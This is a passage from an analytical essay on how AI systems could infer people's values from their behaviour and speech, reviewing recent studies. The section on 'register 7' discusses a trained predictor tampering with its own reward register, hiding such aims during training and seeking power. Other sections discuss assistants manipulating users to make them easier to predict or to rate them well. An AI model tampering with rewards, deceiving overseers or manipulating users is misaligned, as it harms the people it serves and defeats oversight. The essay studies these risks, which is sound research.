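It is still unclear which method is best. Jha and colleagues found that training in varied kitchens beat training with a population of partners on average across the five standard kitchens. Kang and colleagues found the reverse in several of those kitchens, even though they gave the population method far less training. Neither of the two 2026 studies tested the other's method.

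These results are encouraging evidence that agents can infer people's habits and skill. They are much weaker evidence about inferring values, because every Overcooked player wants to make soup and the agent already knows that. AssistanceZero is closer to the real problem because its assistant had to work out which house a person was building, but it relied on recordings of people whose goals the researchers already knew.

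### Nobody to keep the score

A critic of the 2022 proposal pointed out that a predictor intelligent enough to model people isn't safe to train before it has learned human values, but a less intelligent one can't learn them. The designers would have to keep the predictor weak in the simulation and let it become more capable afterwards, among people. But its training score came from the simulated users' built-in reward functions, and people don't have a reward function that designers can use to compute a score.

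Meta-learning removes part of this difficulty, since a predictor with frozen weights can keep learning from Ana's choices without a score. But it can't check its rule for inferring her wants from those choices. If it learned that rule from the wrong mix of simulated smokers, it will misread Ben too, and more observations may only make it more confident.

The proposer gave two replies. The first was that a well-trained skill at learning values might guide the predictor's further learning. This could work if the skill is sound, but nobody can score whether it is sound for people. The second was that even if the predictor's model of human values never changed, the predictor could keep learning about the world, using that model to supply the score. The critic called this an obviously terrible idea because it means giving a powerful AI an imperfect, fixed goal and letting it become superintelligent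 in pursuit of that goal.

A rough calculation supports the critic. Suppose the fixed model rates 999 of every 1,000 plans correctly and wildly overrates the other one. An assistant that picks the highest-rated of ten plans has about a 1 per cent chance of choosing an overrated one. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is nearly certain. The assistant's values haven't got worse, but comparing more plans makes it more likely to find one it overrates.

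The quantilizers that the author considered would do much better here. Even if every overrated plan gets into the top 5 per cent from which they pick, such plans make up only 2 per cent of that group, however many plans the assistant compares. But a 2 per cent risk on each decision becomes an 87 per cent risk of at least one bad choice in 100 decisions. That might be acceptable if people can undo the bad choices, but clearly not if one of them is a catastrophe.

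The other option is to keep getting the score from people. One reader of the proposal thought this needn't take much data, because an assistant could get most of its ability elsewhere, and even many books' worth of evidence about values would be small by comparison. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, recommends a version in which the system learns a reward function from interacting with the user and then optimises it. A later plan by David Silver and Richard Sutton would let users report how satisfied they are and would keep adjusting the reward function to match. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this plan won't work.

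Reported satisfaction does bring back a score, but the 2022 proposal was designed to avoid scores of this kind. Rewarding a predictor for its user's state of mind gives it an incentive to manipulate the user. For example, an assistant can get a good report from Ana by clearing the snow or by talking her into giving one.

### The number in register 7

Byrnes had also objected to the 2022 proposal itself. Suppose the simulation runs on a server, and register 7 of its memory holds the user's final score, calculated from her initial reward function. Training might produce a predictor whose goal is for the user to do well by that function. It might equally produce one whose goal is a large number in register 7. If the park gate is stuck, both will free it, because this gives the user 2 and puts a 2 in the register. The two always behave alike in a secure simulation. Once the predictor is able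 to break into computers, the second kind no longer needs to help the user, because it can write a large number into the register directly.

The author replied that tampering shouldn't be an effective strategy, because the score depends on what the user valued at the start. Similarly, AlphaGo doesn't draw smiley faces on the Go board, because nothing rewards it for doing so. This is a good answer to the worry that the predictor would alter the user to make her easier to please, but it doesn't address Byrnes's question, which was what the trained predictor would actually try to do. Byrnes said that if an AI carries out a plan to kill everyone, it's no consolation that the plan "shouldn't be an effective strategy".

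The author thought that designers might catch the problem by letting the predictor try to break out during training and correcting it when it does, though a deceptive predictor could hold back. Byrnes doubted that anyone could run such training reliably. A predictor that can reach the computer's memory can change its own score or delete the register.

The designers are now in the observer's position, because they can see what the predictor does but have to infer its goal. The two possible goals are like Ana's liking for the park and her liking for left turns, which the observer could not tell apart however many walks Ana took in the old layout. Byrnes added that the goal might be something much odder than a number in a register, since training can attach value to things by coincidence. Some people carry a rabbit's foot for luck, for example, though nothing in human evolution favoured it.

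Small experiments have produced failures of this kind on purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave them their name. An agent misgeneralises its goal when it stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong thing. In the best-known example, an agent learned to reach a coin in training levels that varied a great deal but always had the coin at the far end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran skilfully past it to the end. Including training levels with the coin in other places reduced the problem.

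*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary variety may not be enough. Let $V_\ell(\pi)$ be what policy $\pi$ earns on level $\ell$, and $V^*_\ell$ the most that any policy could earn there. Standard training on random levels looks for the best average, while the alternative looks for the smallest worst-case regret:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\ell\bigl[V_\ell(\pi)\bigr] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_\pi\; \max_\ell\; \bigl[V^*_\ell - V_\ell(\pi)\bigr].$$

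Suppose the coin is worth 1 and lies away from the end in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses only 0.001 on average, so training that stops slightly short of perfection may never correct it. But its worst-case regret is 1, so a method that selects high-regret levels will keep training the agent on levels with the moved coin until it learns to collect it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, training on random levels produced the failure. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

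This is probably the most useful technical answer to Byrnes so far, but it can only use levels that the simulator can produce. It could find a level with a moved coin, but not one where the agent breaks into the server, unless the designers had built that in. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* recommends sealed simulations, which have the same drawback because an effective seal removes the options that would distinguish the two goals.

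An agent that keeps learning after training has some protection because, as a comment under *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* points out, an action stops being unfamiliar once the agent has tried it. The comment makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. Seizing control of the server could well be irreversible. The protection also assumes that something marks the new action as a mistake, so the missing score is a problem here too.

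Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that very capable systems could learn misaligned goals and pursue them by seeking power if developers trained them like the leading models of the time. That could do more harm than a coin-collecting agent with the wrong goal, which only misses a coin.

### Rewarding predictions or rewarding help

The designers' choice of reward matters even if the predictor learns exactly the goal they intended. Suppose an assistant earns points for predicting Ana's turn each evening and can also act in her neighbourhood. She takes the park 88 per cent of the time, so even an assistant that assigns the correct probabilities to her turns has an average log loss of about 0.37. If it locks the park gate, she takes the high street every evening and its log loss falls to zero. If the park is worth 2 more to Ana than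 the high street, locking the gate leaves her worse off by an average of 1.76 an evening.

The 2022 proposal's score adds a reward for service, with weight $\lambda$. If accuracy means predicting her next turn, locking the gate changes the score by

$$0.37 - 1.76\,\lambda,$$

which is still a gain if $\lambda$ is less than about 0.21. Adding a reward for service therefore removes the incentive only if it has enough weight, and the designers would have to choose the weight without knowing every trick that the assistant might find.

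Rewarding the assistant for knowing Ana's reward function, instead of her next turn, would encourage it to experiment on her. It might close her routes one at a time to see how much she minded. An assistant rewarded only for helping her would do this only if it expected the knowledge to help her more than the closures hurt her. Simulating her raises the same problem. If a detailed simulation of Ana could suffer, a reward for accuracy would give the assistant no reason to care about that suffering. The critic who feared that a predictor would simulate every sort of situation thought people underestimate how bad this could be, because they picture situations from their own lives, and they spend much of their lives avoiding bad ones.

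The danger comes from rewarding a system for *actions* that make its predictions more accurate. The ToMnet only output forecasts about episodes that had already happened, so it could not make the behaviour it was predicting any easier to predict. Yudkowsky worries that systems trained to predict people's preferences will look for ways to make prediction easier. In *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope replies that these systems predict without having prediction as a goal, just as people see without organising their lives around seeing well. This is plausible for a system trained like the ToMnet, but much less reassuring for one rewarded for whatever it did to raise its accuracy over many days.

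Prediction also has an advantage over service as an aim for a system. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that, because the aim of predicting is so simple, getting a system to really adopt it is the easiest problem of this kind its authors know of. The aim "serve this person's initial values" is far more complicated and leaves more room for something like register 7.

Designers can get some of both benefits by keeping the two rewards separate. Zhang and colleagues trained their cooking agent to predict the next state of the kitchen, including what its partner would do, and its score with strangers dropped when they removed this part of the training. But the agent's actions were rewarded only for soup, so it gained nothing by trapping its partner in a corner to make the partner's next move easier to predict. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action in a similar way. An assistant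 trained like this would have no reason to lock Ana's gate just to predict her better, though it would still lock it if it wrongly inferred that she preferred the high street.

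## Adding language: inferring values from what people say as well as do

An observer could watch Ana walk home for ten years without learning whether she would mind a scorpion in her bedroom, because she has never found one there. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the *value generalization problem*. People care about far more outcomes than their behaviour reveals, so a system that learns from behaviour has to predict how they value the rest.

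Statistics can sometimes do this. Spotify, for example, predicts which unfamiliar bands someone will enjoy from the tastes of other listeners. But that method needs precedents, and a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe has none. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable, because it can bring about more outcomes that nobody has reacted to before.

### Inferring values from other values

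De Font-Reaulx's answer is that people's values depend on one another. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because scorpions threaten his health and he presumably values that. In general, the value of an outcome $o$ to someone is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is how much she values $o$ for its own sake and the $x_i$ are its possible consequences. The impact on a consequence $x$ is the difference that $o$ makes to her expected value, according to her own beliefs:

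$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \bigl[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\bigr] - \bigl[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\bigr].$$

In his example, Miriam gets a flu jab. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and she thinks the jab cuts her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. Its impact is then $-10 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 0.3 = 2$. If the sore arm is worth −0.5, the jab is worth 1.5 overall. An observer that infers from the jab that she dislikes flu can predict that she would welcome an air filter at work, although she has never shown interest in one. An observer that only assigns a reward of 1.5 to being vaccinated can't predict this, and might book her a second jab that she doesn't need.

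This is a real advantage over a plain reward function, but the formula still leaves a lot open. All three of these Miriams get the jab, and all three value it at 1.5:

| | Value of the jab for its own sake | Value of having flu | Believed risk of flu with the jab | Believed risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to stay well | −0.5 | −10 | 10% | 30% |
| Likes being vaccinated | 1.5 | 0 | 10% | 30% |
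| Wants flu, to get time off work | −0.5 | 10 | 30% | 10% |

The first would welcome an air filter, the second wouldn't care and the third would unplug it. Any set of values fits the formula, because $r(o)$ can account for whatever the consequences don't explain. De Font-Reaulx reaches the sensible answer by assuming that vaccination has no value for its own sake and that Miriam's beliefs about it are roughly right. He cites much neuroscience to show that brains compute expected values, which supports the formula but doesn't show which outcomes people want in the first place.

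So the structure is an assumption, and it needs further assumptions about what people basically want. These are easy to supply for flu and scorpions, since nearly everyone shares them. People have written a great deal about what they want and why, so a system trained on their writing might pick up such assumptions without anyone listing them.

### A language model as an observer

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, usually with the same log loss that trained the ToMnet. A writer's next word depends partly on her goal, so inferring that goal improves the prediction. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect which words the models predict.

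Xie et al. (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, studied a simplified mathematical model of in-context learning. Each training document has a hidden concept, which a good predictor has to infer to continue the document. Given a prompt made of several examples, the same predictor infers the concept they share. They proved that this can work even though such prompts look unlike the training documents.

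The parallel with a meta-learned observer is close. The writers of the text correspond to the training population and supply the prior, while the prompt corresponds to the watched behaviour and updates it. But nobody chose the mix of writers, and it reflects what people write about more than what they want. Someone who is giving up smoking may well write more about cigarettes than someone who smokes contentedly. The text also comes without reward functions, so a model can learn to predict what Ben would say next without separating his wishes from his mistakes. Finally, developers usually train a model further before releasing it, and it then no longer simply predicts what people write.

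Real models may also update badly. Xie and Liang's small test models changed their predictions when the examples were reordered, whereas a Bayesian observer should reach the same posterior whatever the order of Ana's walks.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, tested the updating directly with a task and models from earlier work by Linlu Qiu and others. A simulated traveller has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the traveller wanted. The researchers compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, with an ideal Bayesian assistant. The version without special training agreed with the ideal assistant little more often than chance, which is one time in three.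 The version trained on the travellers' true choices agreed 69 per cent of the time, and the version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed 84 per cent of the time.

The last result is surprising because the ideal assistant's recommendations are sometimes wrong, while the true choices never are. This is probably because the true choice in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet, so it is a noisy guide to what the evidence supports. Enough training on true choices should in theory still lead to the Bayesian optimum, but showing the model what a good observer would conclude seems to help in practice.

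Tsvilodub and colleagues also examined the models' internals. The model trained on true choices held more information about the traveller's preferences than it used in its recommendations. Changing the order of the evidence had little effect on either trained model's performance. This training is a small version of the 2022 proposal, with simulated travellers as the population. It also has the usual limit that every traveller always picked the best flight for her, so the models had no mistakes to interpret.

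In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), a flight-booking assistant updates its beliefs about a customer's preferences from her requests, then uses them to choose from sets of flights she hasn't commented on. What people say can also help distinguish between explanations that fit their choices equally well. If Ana takes the route through the park, she may like the trees or the quiet. Suppose she calls it "the leafy way", and that tree lovers would do so 60 per cent of the time and quiet lovers 10 per cent. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she likes the trees rises to $0.6/(0.6+0.1)$, or about 0.86.

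### Recognising goals from actions alone

Larger models can do some of this with no task-specific training. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave models part of an agent's sequence of actions and a list of possible goals, about 14 on average. The tasks included stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model had to assign every goal a probability and name the most likely one, or several if they tied. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal.

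For comparison, the researchers used a conventional program that works out which actions each goal requires, then counts how many the agent has already taken.

| | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with all actions | Goals named with 10% | Goals named with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 44.8% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 1.3 |
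| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 1.8 |

GPT-OSS-20B's early lead came partly from naming nearly five goals at a time, but given all the actions, it almost matched the conventional program. Because GPT-4o's accuracy stayed flat, Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior knowledge and failed to take in new evidence. I think that is slightly too harsh, because GPT-4o cut the number of goals it named by more than half without losing accuracy, which it couldn't have done by dropping goals at random. But it clearly used the evidence poorly, and its explanations often contradicted its probabilities.

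The prompt required the models to give their probabilities before their reasoning, which may have hurt their performance, and newer models may do better. The tasks were also easier than real life because the true goal was always on the list and the agents followed sensible plans.

### Actions and speech together

A cook has too many possible goals to list. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a kitchen robot called BALI that has to propose possible dishes itself. A person says something vague, such as that they want a sweet breakfast, and starts fetching ingredients. A language model suggests dishes that fit both the words and the actions, and the robot plans a few steps ahead to find an action that would help with the likely dishes.

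The robot can also ask. It does so when its uncertainty about the dish, measured by entropy, exceeds the cost of interrupting:

$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) \;>\; C(t)\,\log n,$$

where $n$ is the number of plausible dishes. The cost $C(t)$ is highest just after a question and falls with time. With four equally likely dishes, the robot asks if $C(t)$ is below 1. If one dish has a probability of 85 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, it asks only if $C(t)$ is below about 0.42.

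Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulations in which a person made one of 30 recipes. The robot didn't know the list of recipes.

| Robot | Unhelpful steps per meal | Best guess correct | Right dish in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| Dialogue only | 13.4 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.9 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions | 4.1 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
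| BALI with questions and a larger model | 3.1 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

Combining words and actions hardly improved the robot's best guess, but it more than halved the number of unhelpful steps. Part of that reduction may come from planning ahead, which the dialogue-only robot didn't do. Letting the robot ask questions then made its best guess much better, and it asked about two per meal on average.

The simulated cooks never made a mistake, changed their minds or said anything untrue about the dish. Three people from the research group also tried a real robot. One asked for "something quick" and began making a smoothie, but the robot started blending while ingredients were still missing.

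### Learning a preference from a few examples

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which scores responses according to what people preferred in the past. Its standards normally stay fixed after training. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a reward model that adapts to examples in its context. Each example consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

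For a new pair of responses, the model estimates the probability $\mu$ that the person would prefer the first, and a number $\tau$ for the strength of the evidence. Together they define a Beta distribution over the true probability, with parameters $\mu\tau$ and $(1-\mu)\tau$. If $\mu$ is 0.8, the standard deviation of this distribution is about 0.16 when $\tau$ is 5 and 0.06 when $\tau$ is 50. Training penalises distributions far from a uniform prior, which stops the model from becoming certain.

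On a standard benchmark, the new model's accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 per cent with 64. A conventional reward model scored 70.2 per cent, so the new model's advantage is flexibility rather than accuracy. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, the new model followed those preferences too, in up to 89 per cent of cases.

In another test, Hong, Tang and Wang reversed some of the examples and checked whether the model reversed the same share of its own decisions on moral dilemmas. With 64 examples, the two shares differed by an average of 7.6 percentage points, which counts as a success. But suppose the examples are Ana's choices, and she made three out of ten of them while distracted. A model that does well on this test would reproduce her distracted choices 30 per cent of the time, when she might want an assistant to ignore them. The method treats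 the odd examples as a minority preference, which is a normative assumption, just as treating them as mistakes would be.

### Preferences people haven't formed yet

So far we have assumed that people know what they want, but Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that shoppers often don't. Someone buying her first hiking boots may never have thought about tread, so she can't say how deep it should be. The paper divides a product's features into those a shopper can judge if asked, those she has to see examples of and those she needs explained.

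In a test of this, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation of at least one of ten features. Afterwards, they could state a preference in 85 per cent of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75 per cent of those where they had asked for an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books who form preferences in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences at the start, but the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6 per cent of the time when the model had to draw out those preferences in up to five turns of conversation. None of the five models tested did better than 56 per cent in any of the three areas. The models asked many questions but never explained a technical feature without being asked. Giving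 two of them the shopper's purchase history didn't help much.

The simulation leaves out a serious difficulty, which is that a real shopper's preference may depend on how the assistant explains the options. Each simulated shopper had a target item from the start, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, so a good explanation could only uncover a preference that was already there. An assistant that teaches Ana about boots could also talk her into the expensive pair, and there may be no earlier preference to compare her choice with.

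### Language models as simulated people

A language model played the shoppers. Language models can play many characters in a training population, and nobody has to write their planners by hand. However, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. The study compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game, unrelated to the Alchemy game described earlier. In each of 144 rounds, players chose one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe. They then took a surprise test on all six.

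People varied a lot, but they tended to explore, learn several recipes and then practise them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B mostly found a recipe that worked and kept making it. They succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human behaviour, but its runs varied too little to represent the range of human behaviour. Even Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, chose goals differently from people.

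This doesn't show that the models are bad at inferring people's goals, since a system can predict choices that it wouldn't make itself. However, telling GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as the human participants helped very little. Simulated users based on such models would probably have too little variety and the wrong habits, much like the reward-maximising builders that prepared AssistanceZero poorly for real people.

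### When words and choices disagree

Real people often reward qualities other than the ones they say they value. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety in AI responses, then rated 29,347 responses. Of the text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest influence on ratings, though the survey hadn't mentioned it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

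People who gave a quality high priority favoured responses from models that other people considered strong on that quality, but didn't reliably favour responses that scored higher on a text measure of it. Their stated priorities were therefore informative about their impressions of a response rather than its measurable features. Specific requests were more useful, since people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

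Longer responses also seemed more factual to people. Suppose Ana says she wants facts and then gives high marks to long answers. Her words and ratings fit two explanations. She may be mistaking length for factual content, in which case an assistant should go by what she said. Or she may enjoy detail and not have thought to mention it, in which case it should go by her ratings.

Economists have a standard way to handle such gaps. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) uses the example of asking people, some time before retirement, how likely they would be to retire in good or bad health. Their answers may differ from their eventual choices because they misjudge their future selves or misreport what they expect. The economists therefore give stated choices a separate function from real ones and model the link between the two. For an observer of both actions and words, the corresponding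 calculation is

$$P(r \mid \text{actions}, \text{words}) \;\propto\; P(r)\; P(\text{actions} \mid r)\; P(\text{words} \mid r, \text{actions}).$$

The last factor is a model of how people talk about what they want. Someone has to supply this model or train a system to learn it.

### Does it settle the matter if Ben says he wants to quit?

Ben's statement is evidence, but its strength depends on why people say such things. If 95 per cent of smokers who want to quit would tell their doctor so, and 70 per cent of those who don't would say the same to avoid a lecture, the statement raises the probability that he wants to quit from 50 to only 58 per cent. If 40 per cent of smokers who want to quit would say it to a friend outside the pub, and 5 per cent of those who don't, the same words raise the probability from 50 to 89 per cent. Because speech is also behaviour, researchers would face the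 same obstacle in measuring these percentages as they did with smokers' complaints.

People may also speak strategically once an assistant acts on what they say. If it clears whichever path its users say they want most, Ana and her neighbour both gain by exaggerating. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) warn that people may misreport their values or deliberately mislead their assistants. A rule that protects the person who would lose most is especially vulnerable to false reports, because a single one can change its result.

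They still recommend using language, by inferring values from people's actions together with the reasons people give for them. They suggest asking why someone made a particular choice, because general questions about values tend to produce incomplete, hypothetical answers. They also want assistants to help people reflect on their priorities, since many people haven't worked them out.

Talking helps most when someone is misinformed. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. Say smoking is worth 2 to him for its own sake, serious illness is worth −100, and he thinks smoking adds 1 percentage point to his risk of it. Smoking is then worth $2 - 1 = 1$ to him. If it really adds 20 points, smoking is worth $2 - 20 = -18$ by his own standards. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an assistant should serve the smoker's current wish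 or the one he would have if he knew the facts. An assistant that can talk can tell him the facts and see what he does.

Ben already knows the facts and smokes anyway. By de Font-Reaulx's formula, either smoking is worth more than 20 to Ben for its own sake or he isn't acting on his own valuation. If he says he hates smoking, most of us would conclude the second. We would trust the statement more if he made it calmly, with nothing to gain, and repeated it over several months. We can't learn these rules for weighing statements from what Ben says, because we would also have to weigh anything he says about which of his statements to trust.

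Language models may have learned such rules already. People often write about addiction, regret and bad decisions, and when they do, they label other people's behaviour as mistaken or sincere. Gorman and Armstrong said a system would need these labels. But a designer who relies on these labels assumes that the writers judged correctly. A model trained mostly on public health leaflets and one trained mostly on pipe-smokers' magazines might predict Ben's next remark equally well but give different answers about whether to hide his cigarettes.
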